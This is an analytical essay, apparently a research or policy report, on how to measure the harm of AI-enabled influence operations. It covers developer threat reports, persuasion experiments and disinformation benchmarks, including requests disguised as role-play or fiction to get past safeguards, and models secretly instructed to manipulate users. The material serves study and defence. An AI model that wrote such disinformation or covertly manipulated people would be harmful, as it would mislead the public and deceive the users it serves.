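The operations with the highest ratings mostly used an existing audience, either someone else's or one they had built years before. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to prepare scripts and posts for Radio Lengo Songo, an FM station in the capital, Bangui. An investigative group had reported that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, set up the station in 2017. The station broadcast the operation's content daily, Telegram channels amplified it, and local news outlets carried it. Anthropic rated this operation Category Four, the highest rating in its report. Across the report's nine cases, Anthropic found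 the widest genuine reach where state media distributed the content.

A second route is to place articles with real news organisations. OpenAI describes one Russian-linked operation that wrote long commentaries on African politics and published many of them under the name of a "Dr Manuel Godsin", who doesn't seem to exist. Investigators found the byline on 53 articles online. Another operation defended a Russian man arrested in Argentina as the alleged leader of a cult. Its Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers, and their posts got fewer than ten reactions each, but regional news sites in Argentina published some of its articles. Both operations got a low Category Four rating for these placements, despite having almost no audience of their own on social media.

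The two campaigns that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 went further. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used their names to pitch articles about the war between the US and Iran to small and medium-sized publications. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that about a dozen outlets published nearly 100 articles, and that one of the outlets had almost 2 million followers on Facebook. The same operators also produced batches of social media comments, which got few likes, views or replies. The comparison is useful because the operators and the war were the same and mainly the channel differed. But an outlet's follower count does not show how many people read a particular article, and nobody has published readership figures for these.

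Some of the publications were more selective than others. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) notes that one fake author posted on Daily Kos, a progressive US site, in a community section where anyone can publish without staff review. Middle East Monitor, based in Britain, published at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors.

The Russian campaign in Latin America relied on even less text. Its operators told their superiors that they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis. According to NPR, a Peruvian outlet confirmed that one such event happened. A Polish news site then reported on it, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban for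 Bandera's supporters. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that the two campaigns were rated 4 and 5 out of 6. The Russian one was the first that OpenAI had put in Category Five, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

The Russian campaign, which had the higher rating, may have depended less on AI. Its operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and AI-generated fakes were a minority of their work. The Iranians used it to polish their articles. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that this helped them write text authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which would have been much harder for a similar Iranian operation a few years ago. If Linvill is right, the model's marginal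 harm (the harm that would not have occurred without it) could be greater in the Category Four Iranian campaign than in the Category Five Russian one.

Looking respectable isn't enough to get an audience, though. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel that ranked countries by "sovereignty" in a way that flattered Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that the institute's listed experts included at least three people with past or present ties to the Council, none of whom had heard of it. The institute's posts got few views, but related Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, enough for the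 low end of Category Three.

### Topic and channel

| Operation | What investigators saw it produce | Main channel | Category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese posts on data centres and tariffs | Short comments and cartoons | Fake accounts on X | One |
| LKM Company | At least 8,913 articles | Its own websites and fake accounts | Two |
| "Stop News" | Short videos, posts and articles | Its own websites and channels | Two |
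| International Burke Institute | Promotional posts | Its own accounts and Telegram channels | Low Three |
| Rybar | Posts and comments | Accounts with large followings | High Three |
| "Dr Manuel Godsin" | Long articles, 53 under that name | African news sites | Low Four |
| Radio Lengo Songo | Daily scripts and posts | FM radio and local news outlets | Four |
| Iranian fake journalists | Nearly 100 articles | Small and medium-sized publications | Four |
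| Russian campaign in Latin America | Internal reports and some forgeries | Schools, news outlets and a politician | Five |

All of these operations were political, so topic doesn't explain why their ratings run from One to Five. Giving political content more weight would multiply every row's score by the same number and leave the order unchanged. Output doesn't explain the order either, since the network with almost 9,000 articles is rated two categories below the one with fewer than 100.

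The table overstates how much the channel matters, because the Breakout Scale defines its upper categories by channel. An operation that gets an article into a mainstream outlet is in Category Four even if nobody reads the article. The views of the six Rybar posts and the weak response to the Iranians' comments are better evidence that the channel matters, because they don't depend on the scale. NPR also reports that OpenAI judged the placed stories in the October cases to have reached more people than the fake accounts did. Together, this evidence suggests that who will distribute a political falsehood is a much better predictor of its reach than the fact that it is political.

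The cases can't show that topic has no effect, because that would require a similar set of operations about health or finance, and the developers' reports on influence operations contain hardly any. Political falsehoods might still reach more people on average than financial ones distributed in the same way. But reach varies so much among political operations that the average would be of little use in predicting the reach of any one of them.

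### What the developers can't see

Developers choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says it reported the most notable and novel examples it found rather than typical misuse, so the average operation probably reaches fewer people than the average case in its report. But the report may also understate how many people these operations could have reached, because Anthropic often sees operations while their operators are still building them, and it closed several accounts before they could attract an audience. A small audience may therefore mean that an operation was weak or only that Anthropic stopped it early.

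Each developer also sees only the use of its own models. The operators of "Stop News" made videos with other companies' tools, and the Chinese programme in the February 2026 report ran models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on its own computers. Anthropic says it cannot follow an operation once the content goes live. After that, it depends on open-source research, public reporting and data from other companies. Some of the strongest cases began with outside help. The Bangui case, for example, started with a tip from investigators who track Wagner.

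Operators' own claims about their reach are a poor substitute for independent figures. The Russian operators in Latin America took credit for events they had nothing to do with, according to NPR. Staff reporting to a superior and companies selling influence to clients have an obvious reason to exaggerate.

The developers also rate the impact themselves, and their ratings can be wrong. OpenAI first put "Stop News" in Category Three because the operation seemed to have partnerships with British websites. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, and other researchers later showed that the partnerships were probably fictional. OpenAI then lowered the rating to Category Two.

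The line between Two and Three seems especially uncertain. Anthropic gave a Three to an automated fake-news operation in Bangladesh that posted videos on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, although it found no evidence that they reached an audience beyond the accounts that posted them. By that standard, "Stop News" would arguably also be a Three. Anthropic gave only a Two to an Iranian opposition network with its own television and radio outlets, whereas the radio station in Bangui helped an operation earn a Four. The difference may be that other news outlets carried the Bangui content, but Anthropic doesn't explain it in the report.

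For the Iranian opposition network, the rating may also miss the main harm. The operators had Claude imitate a real activist in live conversations with the activist's contacts, who apparently didn't know they were talking to a machine. An operation like that can do serious damage to a few dozen people without ever spreading. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* criticises the Breakout Scale for suiting operations that seek a mass audience and missing those that build relationships with individuals. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) goes further, arguing that visibility is only an intermediate measure and that what matters is how people's behaviour changed compared with what they would have done anyway. None of the developers' reports measures that change.

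### Storm-1516

A long-running Russian operation that Microsoft calls Storm-1516 concentrates on single stories. It typically invents a specific scandal, supports it with a staged video or a forged document, and relies on paid or sympathetic accounts to spread it. One of its best-known stories, from late 2023, was the false claim that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought two yachts with American aid money. Some US politicians repeated or alluded to it.

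In a 2026 study in *PNAS*, Linvill's group at Clemson, which has followed Storm-1516 since its early days, traced how the operation's stories about Zelensky moved into online conversation and Google searches. Fake accounts can easily inflate views and reposts, but searches don't depend on the operation's own accounts, so a rise in searches for an invented purchase suggests that real people have heard of it. It doesn't show that they believed it, since someone who searches for Zelensky's yachts may be trying to check the story and may find a correction.

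The contrast with LKM Company is hard for an evaluator to capture. In a count of outputs, writing one convincing story for an operation like Storm-1516 adds one item, while filling 70 unread websites adds thousands. Weighting by topic would treat the two alike. It would be more useful to know whether a model can invent a story that experienced propagandists would choose to promote, but counting completed requests doesn't measure that.

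### When nobody needs to share it

The strongest argument for counting volume comes from content that hardly any people read. The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Russian Telegram channels in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, estimated that the network published more than 3.6 million articles a year. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that the network's English-language site had fewer than 1,000 visitors a month. By the measures used so far, the network's reach per article is close to zero.

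However, search engines can index those articles, and chatbots can pick them up during training or when they search the web to answer a question. NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It put each claim to each chatbot in three ways, one of which imitated a user who wanted to spread the claim. The chatbots repeated the false claims in about 33% of the 450 answers, and 56 answers linked to Pravda articles.

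Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much less of this. Of 416 answers from four chatbots, 5% repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites. In most of the answers that referred to those sites, the chatbot described the claims as unverified or disputed. The researchers doubt that the network has manipulated chatbots in general. They think its sites appear in answers mainly when reliable sources have published little on the question, which is known as a data void.

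The choice of questions could explain much of the difference. NewsGuard picked claims that it knew the network had promoted, and some of its prompts asked for false content. Such a test shows what can go wrong, but not how often it happens to ordinary users. Both audits date from 2025, and developers have since replaced most of the models tested.

The number of people affected depends on how many ask a chatbot about the claim. If 100,000 people asked in a month, then at NewsGuard's rate about 33,000 would get an answer that repeats the claim, and at the lower rate about 5,000 would. Either number is larger than the English site's monthly readership. But if only 1,000 people asked, which is more plausible for an obscure claim, only 50 would get such an answer at the lower rate. Neither audit measured what real users ask, so the true figure is unknown.

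The data-void explanation also implies that volume matters more for some questions than for others. As a simplification, if a chatbot drew on web pages in proportion to how many address a question, 50 Pravda pages would make up about 5% of what it found alongside 1,000 reliable pages, but about 91% alongside only 5. Real search engines also consider how trustworthy a site is, so the actual effect should be smaller. Still, a thousand articles spread over a thousand neglected questions could affect chatbots' answers more than a thousand articles about one famous event. Sorting articles by broad topic would miss this difference, since an obscure claim about a Ukrainian laboratory and a famous one about Zelensky are both political.

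This is a reason to be careful with low ratings on the Breakout Scale. LKM Company's articles were in Category Two because few people engaged with them, but Anthropic notes that the operators wrote them partly to raise their sites' search rankings. OpenAI put another Russian-linked operation, whose Telegram channel had only 1,755 subscribers, at the upper end of Category Two. A site affiliated with the Pravda network regularly reposted the channel's posts word for word, so chatbots could have come across them even though few people did. Nobody seems to have tested whether chatbots repeated them.

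## What experiments show about persuasion and sharing, by topic

People partly choose what they see, so records of what they saw can't show how much harm each exposure did. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning what people see. Researchers can then estimate whether people would share a story and how much one exposure changes a belief, which is the easiest part of harm per exposure to measure.

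### Willingness to share

Bashardoust, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2024), in *Comparing the willingness to share for human-generated vs. AI-generated fake news*, showed 988 US adults 20 false statements about COVID-19, ten written by people and ten by GPT-4. Participants weren't told which were which, or that all were false. They rated the accuracy of each statement and said whether they would share it on social media.

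Participants judged the human-written statements accurate 49.6% of the time and GPT-4's 36.3% of the time. They were willing to share 11.59% of the human-written statements and 11.94% of GPT-4's, a difference that could easily be chance. Belief and willingness to share were only weakly correlated (0.16), so people may still be as willing to share a story they find less believable.

The comparison of beliefs probably favours the human writers. Their statements came from fact-checking sites and an earlier study, so most had already attracted attention, whereas GPT-4's were answers to a one-line request for an incorrect statement about COVID-19. An earlier experiment by Spitale and colleagues had the opposite result. People rated false tweets as more accurate when GPT-3 had written them. Bashardoust and colleagues suggest that the results differ because ordinary people's tweets contain mistakes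 that readers take as a warning, and news items seldom contain such mistakes.

A tiny difference in sharing could matter, because infectiousness (R) depends on how many people see a repost and what share of them repost it. If audiences are the same size, a rise in the sharing rate from 11.59% to 11.94% increases R by 3%. That would raise an R of 0.9 to 0.927 and the expected cascade from 10 users to about 14. An experiment of this size is too small to show whether such a difference is real, so its result is compatible with AI-written stories having noticeably larger or smaller cascades.

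All 20 statements were about the pandemic, so the experiment can't show whether AI authorship affects sharing more on some topics than on others. The data from X didn't settle that question either.

### Propaganda articles, with and without AI

The best-known experiment on AI-written propaganda, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024), used GPT-3, a model that is now very old. The researchers took six articles from covert Iranian or Russian campaigns and had GPT-3 write three new articles on each subject. In December 2021, they surveyed 8,221 US adults. Each person read articles on two of the subjects and said whether they agreed with the main claim for each of the six. Their answers on the four subjects they hadn't read about served as the comparison.

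| | Share who agreed with the claim |
| --- | --- |
| Read nothing on the subject | 24.4% |
| Read a GPT-3 article | 43.5% |
| Read a GPT-3 article that made the intended claim | 45.6% |
| Read a GPT-3 article from an edited prompt | 46.4% |
| Read the original propaganda | 47.4% |

The original articles raised agreement by 23 points and GPT-3's by 19. An operator who replaced human writers with GPT-3 would have lost a little persuasiveness per article and saved most of the labour. If the operator also edited the prompts and picked the most persuasive of the three outputs on each subject, agreement would reach 52.7%. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers used the survey answers to identify the best articles, and an operator would have to guess. Still, it shows that volume can raise harm per exposure by giving the operator more drafts to choose from.

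Results varied between subjects and between articles on the same subject. Two of GPT-3's three articles claiming that Saudi Arabia would help pay for the US border wall did significantly worse than the original. One of the three claiming that the US had attacked a region of Syria for its oil also did significantly worse. All six subjects concerned US foreign policy or its border, so the experiment doesn't allow a comparison with health or finance.

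*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied a real operation that switched to AI. DC Weekly, a fake American news site with ties to Russia, helped spread the false story about Zelensky's yachts. Until September 2023 it mostly copied articles from outlets such as The Gateway Pundit and RT. On 20 September it began using a language model to rewrite other outlets' stories. Some articles went online with parts of the model's instructions still in them, in one case a note that the article took a cynical tone about NATO and the US government.

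Wack and colleagues collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in the busier part of the earlier period. They can't rule out that something else, such as the number of staff, changed at the same time.

They also report that the site covered a wider range of subjects. One of their measures is entropy:

H = −Σ p_i log p_i

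where p_i is the share of an article devoted to subject i. H is zero for an article about one subject and rises as the article mixes more of them. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers calculated H for each article and then took the average. A site that began covering ten new subjects, with one subject per article, would show no increase. The change in sources is more convincing. AI allowed the operators to take stories from Fox News and Russian-language state media and give them the slant they wanted, where previously they had needed sources that already had it. Guns and crime became more prominent, even after the researchers accounted for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

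To test persuasiveness, Wack and colleagues drew ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and surveyed 880 US adults. Articles from both periods persuaded readers. The earlier ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference wasn't significant. Readers found the site equally credible whichever period the articles came from. They were also no less willing to share articles from after the switch to AI, which agrees with Bashardoust and colleagues' result on a different topic.

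In the harm formula, n therefore rose 2.4-fold while h stayed about the same. Expected harm would also have risen 2.4-fold if each article had kept the same number of readers, but the study didn't measure readership. Most of the articles were probably meant to make the site look like a working newsroom, rather than to persuade anyone in particular, so that a dozen or so invented stories would seem credible there. The filler would then cause harm by increasing the effect of the yacht story, and neither a count of articles nor an average of their persuasiveness would measure that harm.

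### Persuasion in conversation

A chatbot can answer objections, which an article can't. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested chatbot persuasion on 76,977 UK adults, using 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

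A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% (about 3 points) more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and the gap for GPT-4.5 was 52% (about 3.6 points). These figures imply that the written messages moved people by about 7 points and the conversations by 10 or more. Conversations were most persuasive when the model included many factual claims, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

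Many of those claims were wrong. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But inaccuracy itself didn't seem to make models more persuasive. When the researchers told another model to make up information, its claims became slightly less accurate and it was no more persuasive. A test that counts only false statements would therefore miss much of what makes a model persuasive, as fact-checkers' flags missed most of the harmful vaccine headlines on Facebook.

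*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares newer models with skilled people, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. On ten UK policy issues, the models beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. The advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the models to the length and speed of a human's messages, which suggests that it came from how much the models could write in the time available.

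AI's advantage over human persuaders ranged from 3.0 points on one issue to 9.6 on another. This advantage roughly measures marginal harm so, taken at face value, the added harm per conversation could be three times as high on some political issues as on others. Some of that range must be noise, because each issue accounts for only about a tenth of the conversations. All the issues are matters of public policy, so the threefold range lies within a single topic. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) covers immigration and the minimum wage, but its human comparison, a short video, covers only immigration.

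A threefold difference is small next to the differences in reach, such as the 2,600-fold gap in views between two of the Rybar network's posts. Hackenburg and colleagues say that, for digital content in general, exposure varies far more than persuasiveness per exposure. This is a good argument for giving priority to reach when evaluating posts and articles, although reach means something different for conversations.

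### A route with no cascade

Nobody reposts a private conversation, so it counts as a cascade of one user. The average false cascade in the 2018 Twitter data had 43 users. A spread weight based on that data would count 1,000 persuasive conversations as equal to about 23 false posts, and a weight based on reposts alone would give the conversations zero weight.

Volume is a better measure here because the number of conversations roughly matches the number of people reached. However, an operator has to get people to have those conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot that people already use could persuade them without their noticing. They built their own assistant and had registered voters use it for four weeks, then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to groups for eight more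 weeks. For one group, the assistant argued against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The others used an unmodified assistant, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
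| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 point | 21 points |

After five weeks, only a third of the hidden-persuasion group had encountered the subject. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to the assistant's home page, but 40% of the group never encountered it.

Velez and colleagues emphasise how rarely the opportunity arose, but that explains only part of the gap. If the hidden arguments had no effect on people who never saw one, the average effect on those who did was

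0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations

or less than a sixth of the effect of one open conversation. Most of the gap therefore remains even among people whom the arguments reached. The assistant mentioned basic income at most once per relevant session and only in passing, which is evidently much weaker than a conversation about it.

Topic does affect reach in this setting, though not through reposts. The researchers chose basic income partly because it fits into everyday questions about jobs and money. Users brought up abortion, immigration and the war in Iran less often. Arguments for basic income were also easier to work into conversations than arguments against it. They reached 65% of the people assigned to hear them, while arguments against it reached 56%. A weight for chatbot persuasion would need data on what users ask about, which Twitter cascades don't provide.

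The result doesn't cover operators who approach people directly, like those who had Claude imitate an activist in chats with the activist's contacts. Those conversations start because the target trusts the supposed sender.

### Public policy, finance and health

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of topics. Its experiments on public policy, finance and health involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a policy, divided an imaginary sum between two investment funds, or chose between two fictional food supplements. One group discussed the choice with Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to promote one side. A second group did the same, but the model also had instructions to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. A third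 group read cards that favoured one side.

The table covers people who initially leaned against the side being promoted. The percentages are calculated from the published counts. The odds ratio is the odds of switching after talking to the manipulative model divided by the odds after reading the cards.

| Share who switched sides | Public policy | Finance | Health |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After reading cards | 31% | 35% | 46% |
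| After talking to the model | 46% | 62% | 41% |
| After talking to the model told to manipulate | 49% | 65% | 55% |
| Odds ratio, manipulative model against cards | 2.10 | 3.44 | 1.42 |

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the model was most effective in finance and least effective in health, and that results on one topic didn't reliably predict results on another. A developer who tested the model only on public policy would have underestimated the effect in finance. In health, the model without manipulative instructions did no better than the cards.

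However, the ranking depends heavily on how persuasive the cards were. Health has the lowest odds ratio, but more people switched sides in health than in public policy after talking to the manipulative model. The health cards were more persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews by other users. The pattern is even clearer among people who were neutral or already leaned towards the promoted side. The odds ratio for a strengthened view was 4.76 in finance and 1.04 in health, yet only 49% of those who talked to the model about finance ended up with a stronger view, compared with 59% for health. The finance ratio is so high mainly because only 17% of those who read the finance cards strengthened their view.

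This is the same issue as the choice of baseline for marginal harm. The odds ratio is the better guide to how much a chatbot adds to one-sided reading material, while the share who switched is closer to the total effect. An evaluator couldn't use either directly as h in the formula, because the tasks differed along with the topics. Moving money between imaginary funds isn't the same size of change as reversing a view on farm subsidies, and choosing the wrong supplement might do no harm.

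The topics ranked differently when measured by participants' actions. With the manipulative model, the odds ratio for agreeing to sign a petition was 1.34, while those for asking to see a financial or health adviser were 1.20 and 1.07. When participants had to give up or risk part of their bonus, finance had the highest odds ratio (1.52), followed by public policy (1.25). Results also varied by country, with significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US.

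The study also gives evidence against counting bad outputs. In the policy experiments, 30.3% of the model's responses contained a manipulative tactic when it was told to manipulate, and 8.8% did when it was told only to promote a side. The shares of people who switched, 49% and 46%, weren't significantly different. Appeals to fear and guilt, two of the most common tactics, were associated with less persuasion. A score based on the number of manipulative responses would have made the first version look more than three times as dangerous as the second, though their effects on people were almost the same.

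Akbulut and colleagues studied a chatbot that manipulates its own user. They didn't test models as tools for writing disinformation that someone else distributes, so the differences they found between topics may not apply to false articles.

### Repetition and belief

Volume can also persuade people through repetition. People tend to judge a statement as truer if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* reports the effect for trivia, rumours, marketing claims and fake news headlines, and in people aged from 5 to 80. The usual explanation is that a repeated statement is easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

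Most experiments used three repetitions or fewer. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 9 times in one experiment and up to 27 times in another. Perceived truth kept rising, but by less each time, roughly following a logarithmic curve:

perceived truth after k exposures ≈ a + b ln k

where a is the rating after one exposure and b sets how strongly repetition works. The second exposure adds 0.69b. Going from 9 exposures to 27 adds 1.10b, the same as going from 1 to 3, although it takes 18 more exposures instead of 2.

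The effect of extra volume therefore depends on who sees it. Suppose 1,000 people have each seen a false claim once, and an operator can buy 1,000 more exposures. Showing the claim once more to everyone adds 1,000 × 0.69b, or about 690b. Showing it ten more times to 100 of them adds 100 × ln 11 × b, or about 240b. The harm formula, with a constant h, would give the same harm for both. A small share of users sees most of the misinformation on social media, so real campaigns may often be closer to the second case. If so, doubling their output would do much less than double the harm.

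Language models could make repetition harder to notice. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* contrasts older campaigns, in which many accounts post the same hand-written message, with campaigns that use AI to reword it. A volume count would treat 50 rewordings as 50 items, though someone who reads them all has seen one claim 50 times. To measure repetition, an evaluator would do better to count distinct claims and estimate how often each person is likely to see them.

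The effect probably also fades. *The Trajectory of Truth* explains that the leading theories predict this because the feeling of familiarity and the ease of processing should both weaken with time. Velez and colleagues, who surveyed participants weekly, found no clear sign that hidden persuasion built up over eight weeks. But people in that group averaged only two or three conversations that mentioned basic income, so this was hardly a test of heavy repetition.

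### Paid attention, fading effects and real actions

Almost all of these experiments paid people for their attention. Of the 3,610 people Bashardoust and colleagues recruited, only 1,185 finished the survey and passed its attention tests. People scrolling through a feed take no such test, and Meta counts a view after a quarter of a second. An effect measured per article read will therefore be too large per view. If one in ten people who saw a link to a GPT-3 propaganda article opened and read it, and the rest were unaffected, the 19-point effect would shrink to about 2 points per view. Even Velez and colleagues paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, so hidden persuasion might reach fewer people in ordinary use.

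Researchers also usually measure beliefs within minutes. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the *Science* study a month later, 36 to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained. The follow-up in the comparison with expert humans came after five to ten months. By then, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero.

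How much this fading matters depends on the harm. A false story about a candidate only has to affect a voter until election day, and a scam only has to work until the victim sends the money. A false belief about vaccines can do harm whenever the next dose is due. Two topics with the same immediate effect could therefore need quite different values of h.

Finally, getting people to act differs from changing their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports on 14,779 UK adults who talked to a model about one of eight real petitions and could then sign it with their name and email address. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another, and the results were fairly consistent across the eight causes. But the models and instructions that changed opinions most were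 not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the effects on opinions and on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first study, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Supplying facts was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures.

One likely reason is that opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while signatures came mainly from those who already did. A false story that convinces nobody new could therefore still do harm by moving believers to act. However, the correlations are across models and strategies, not topics. Whether people act most readily on the topics where they change their minds most easily remains untested. Signing a petition is also a much smaller step than refusing a vaccine.

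## What tests of language models count at present

Most published tests of disinformation measure volume by reporting a percentage of requests or answers, with each one counted equally. They differ a lot in what testers ask for and what counts as a failure.

### Compliance rates

A compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that a model carries out. Testers who disguise their requests to get past a model's safeguards usually call it an attack success rate. An early benchmark, *HarmBench* (2024), has 510 harmful behaviours in seven categories, one of which is misinformation and disinformation. It treats rewordings of a request as part of the attack, so they don't add to the number of behaviours. Attacks succeeded most often in the misinformation category on Llama 2 and the GPT models of the time, and in the category for chemical and biological weapons and drugs on two other models. Within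 the misinformation category, a false story about an election counts the same as one about a bank.

*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) is a current equivalent, updated every week. The researchers' software collects about a million articles and posts a week from outlets and accounts linked to Russia, China and Iran, and extracts potentially harmful claims. A language model rates each claim from 1 to 10 for how harmful it would be if it were false and a large share of citizens believed it. The researchers keep only the high-harm claims, exclude any that a fact-checking model has labelled true, and sample 50. For each claim, they ask each of 17 models four times for social media content that supports it. The requests range from a plain one to one that asks the model to play a news influencer or campaigner.

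Another model judges whether each response restates the claim, makes it more harmful or removes most of the harm. The compliance rate is the share of responses that restate the claim or make it more harmful, and the integrity score is the share of all other responses. Integrity scores ranged from 9.3% for Ministral 14B to 91.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Each claim's harm rating is based on the assumption that a large share of citizens believes it. This amounts to giving r the same high value for every claim in the harm formula, so a claim that would be disastrous if widely believed can enter the test even if hardly anyone would see it. The compliance rate also counts a response that restates a claim the same as one that embellishes it. The Ministral models embellished claims in 62 to 67% of responses, while GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 44.5% of requests but never embellished.

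The definition of compliance can matter more than the choice of model. Claude Opus 5 wrote a post in 55.8% of cases but usually weakened or removed the claim, so its compliance rate was 13.2%. A tester who counted every post as a success would have reported a rate four times as high. *What Counts as Attack Success* (2026) reviews 76 papers, compares eight evaluators on the same 2,080 responses, and describes how such differences arise. An evaluator that searches for refusal phrases counts a misleading answer as a successful attack because the answer contains no such phrases. Other evaluators may not count it if their criteria for harm leave out misinformation.

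A model can also have a low compliance rate because it refuses political requests in general. When Quelle and colleagues asked for posts about harmless political claims, many of the models with high integrity scores refused those too. For all but one of the Chinese models, compliance was 55 to 78 percentage points lower for posts about well-founded criticism of China than for posts about harmless claims. A model that avoids politics will do well on a test made up of political claims, but might still write false stories about medicine or shares.

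### Developers' own tests

Developers publish some of their test results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models, and elsewhere. In a 2026 update on election safeguards, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to 100% of election-related requests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. The test included both legitimate requests, which the model should fulfil, and harmful ones, which it should decline, so a single figure doesn't distinguish needless refusals from harmful answers. In longer simulated conversations that imitated the tactics of influence operations step by step, the rates were 94% for Opus 4.7 and 90% for Sonnet 4.6.

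Two safety tests can rank the same two models differently. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that it gave fewer failed and borderline responses than Opus 4.8 in a new set of multi-turn election tests. On *InfoOps Bench*, Opus 5 did worse, complying with 13.2% of requests compared with about 3% for Opus 4.8. Both results could be right, because one test uses conversations about elections and the other uses separate requests to promote current claims from foreign propaganda outlets.

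Anthropic also tests whether a model can run a whole campaign by itself. According to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the test, the model gets tools for simulated social media platforms, where it must overcome moderation and opposition. One scenario is a campaign to discourage people from voting. The testers use a version of the model with less training to refuse harmful requests, so that they measure its ability rather than its safeguards. Anthropic again ran a test of autonomous influence operations for its September 2026 system card. Such tests come closer to measuring distribution than article counts do, but a simulated platform can't show how many real people a campaign would reach.

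### Health disinformation audits

Some researchers test a single topic. Menz, Kuderer and colleagues (2024), in *Current safeguards, risk mitigation, and transparency measures of large language models*, asked chatbots in 2023 to write health disinformation. Claude 2 refused every request. GPT-4 wrote the disinformation when used through ChatGPT but refused through Microsoft's Copilot. When the researchers tried Copilot again 12 weeks later, it no longer refused, according to the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*. These audits therefore measure a platform's safeguards at a particular time, not only those of the underlying model.

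Modi, Alex and colleagues repeated the audit in November 2025 (*Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, 2026). They sent 90 requests to each of six platforms. A third asked directly for disinformation, a third asked the model to play a character, and a third presented the task as fiction. An answer counted as disinformation if it stated the false claim as fact with no correction or disclaimer. The last column below is calculated from the published counts.

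| Platform | Direct | Character | Fiction | All 90 requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok | 63% | 33% | 83% | 60% |
| Gemini | 0% | 100% | 93% | 64% |
| Copilot | 47% | 70% | 83% | 67% |
| Meta AI | 47% | 93% | 80% | 73% |

Grok had the worst result for direct requests, but the best overall result of the four platforms that produced any disinformation. The overall figure weights the three kinds of request equally, which is as much a choice as weighting topics equally. Gemini belongs with ChatGPT and Claude if real operators mostly ask directly, but is one of the worst if they mostly disguise their requests. Even a result of zero is somewhat uncertain, since a platform that complied with 3% of such requests would have about a 6% chance of passing all 90.

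The audit covers six claims, including that sugar causes cancer, that vaccines cause autism and that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19. The overall rate counts them equally, though the claim about vaccines could do far more harm than the one about sugar.

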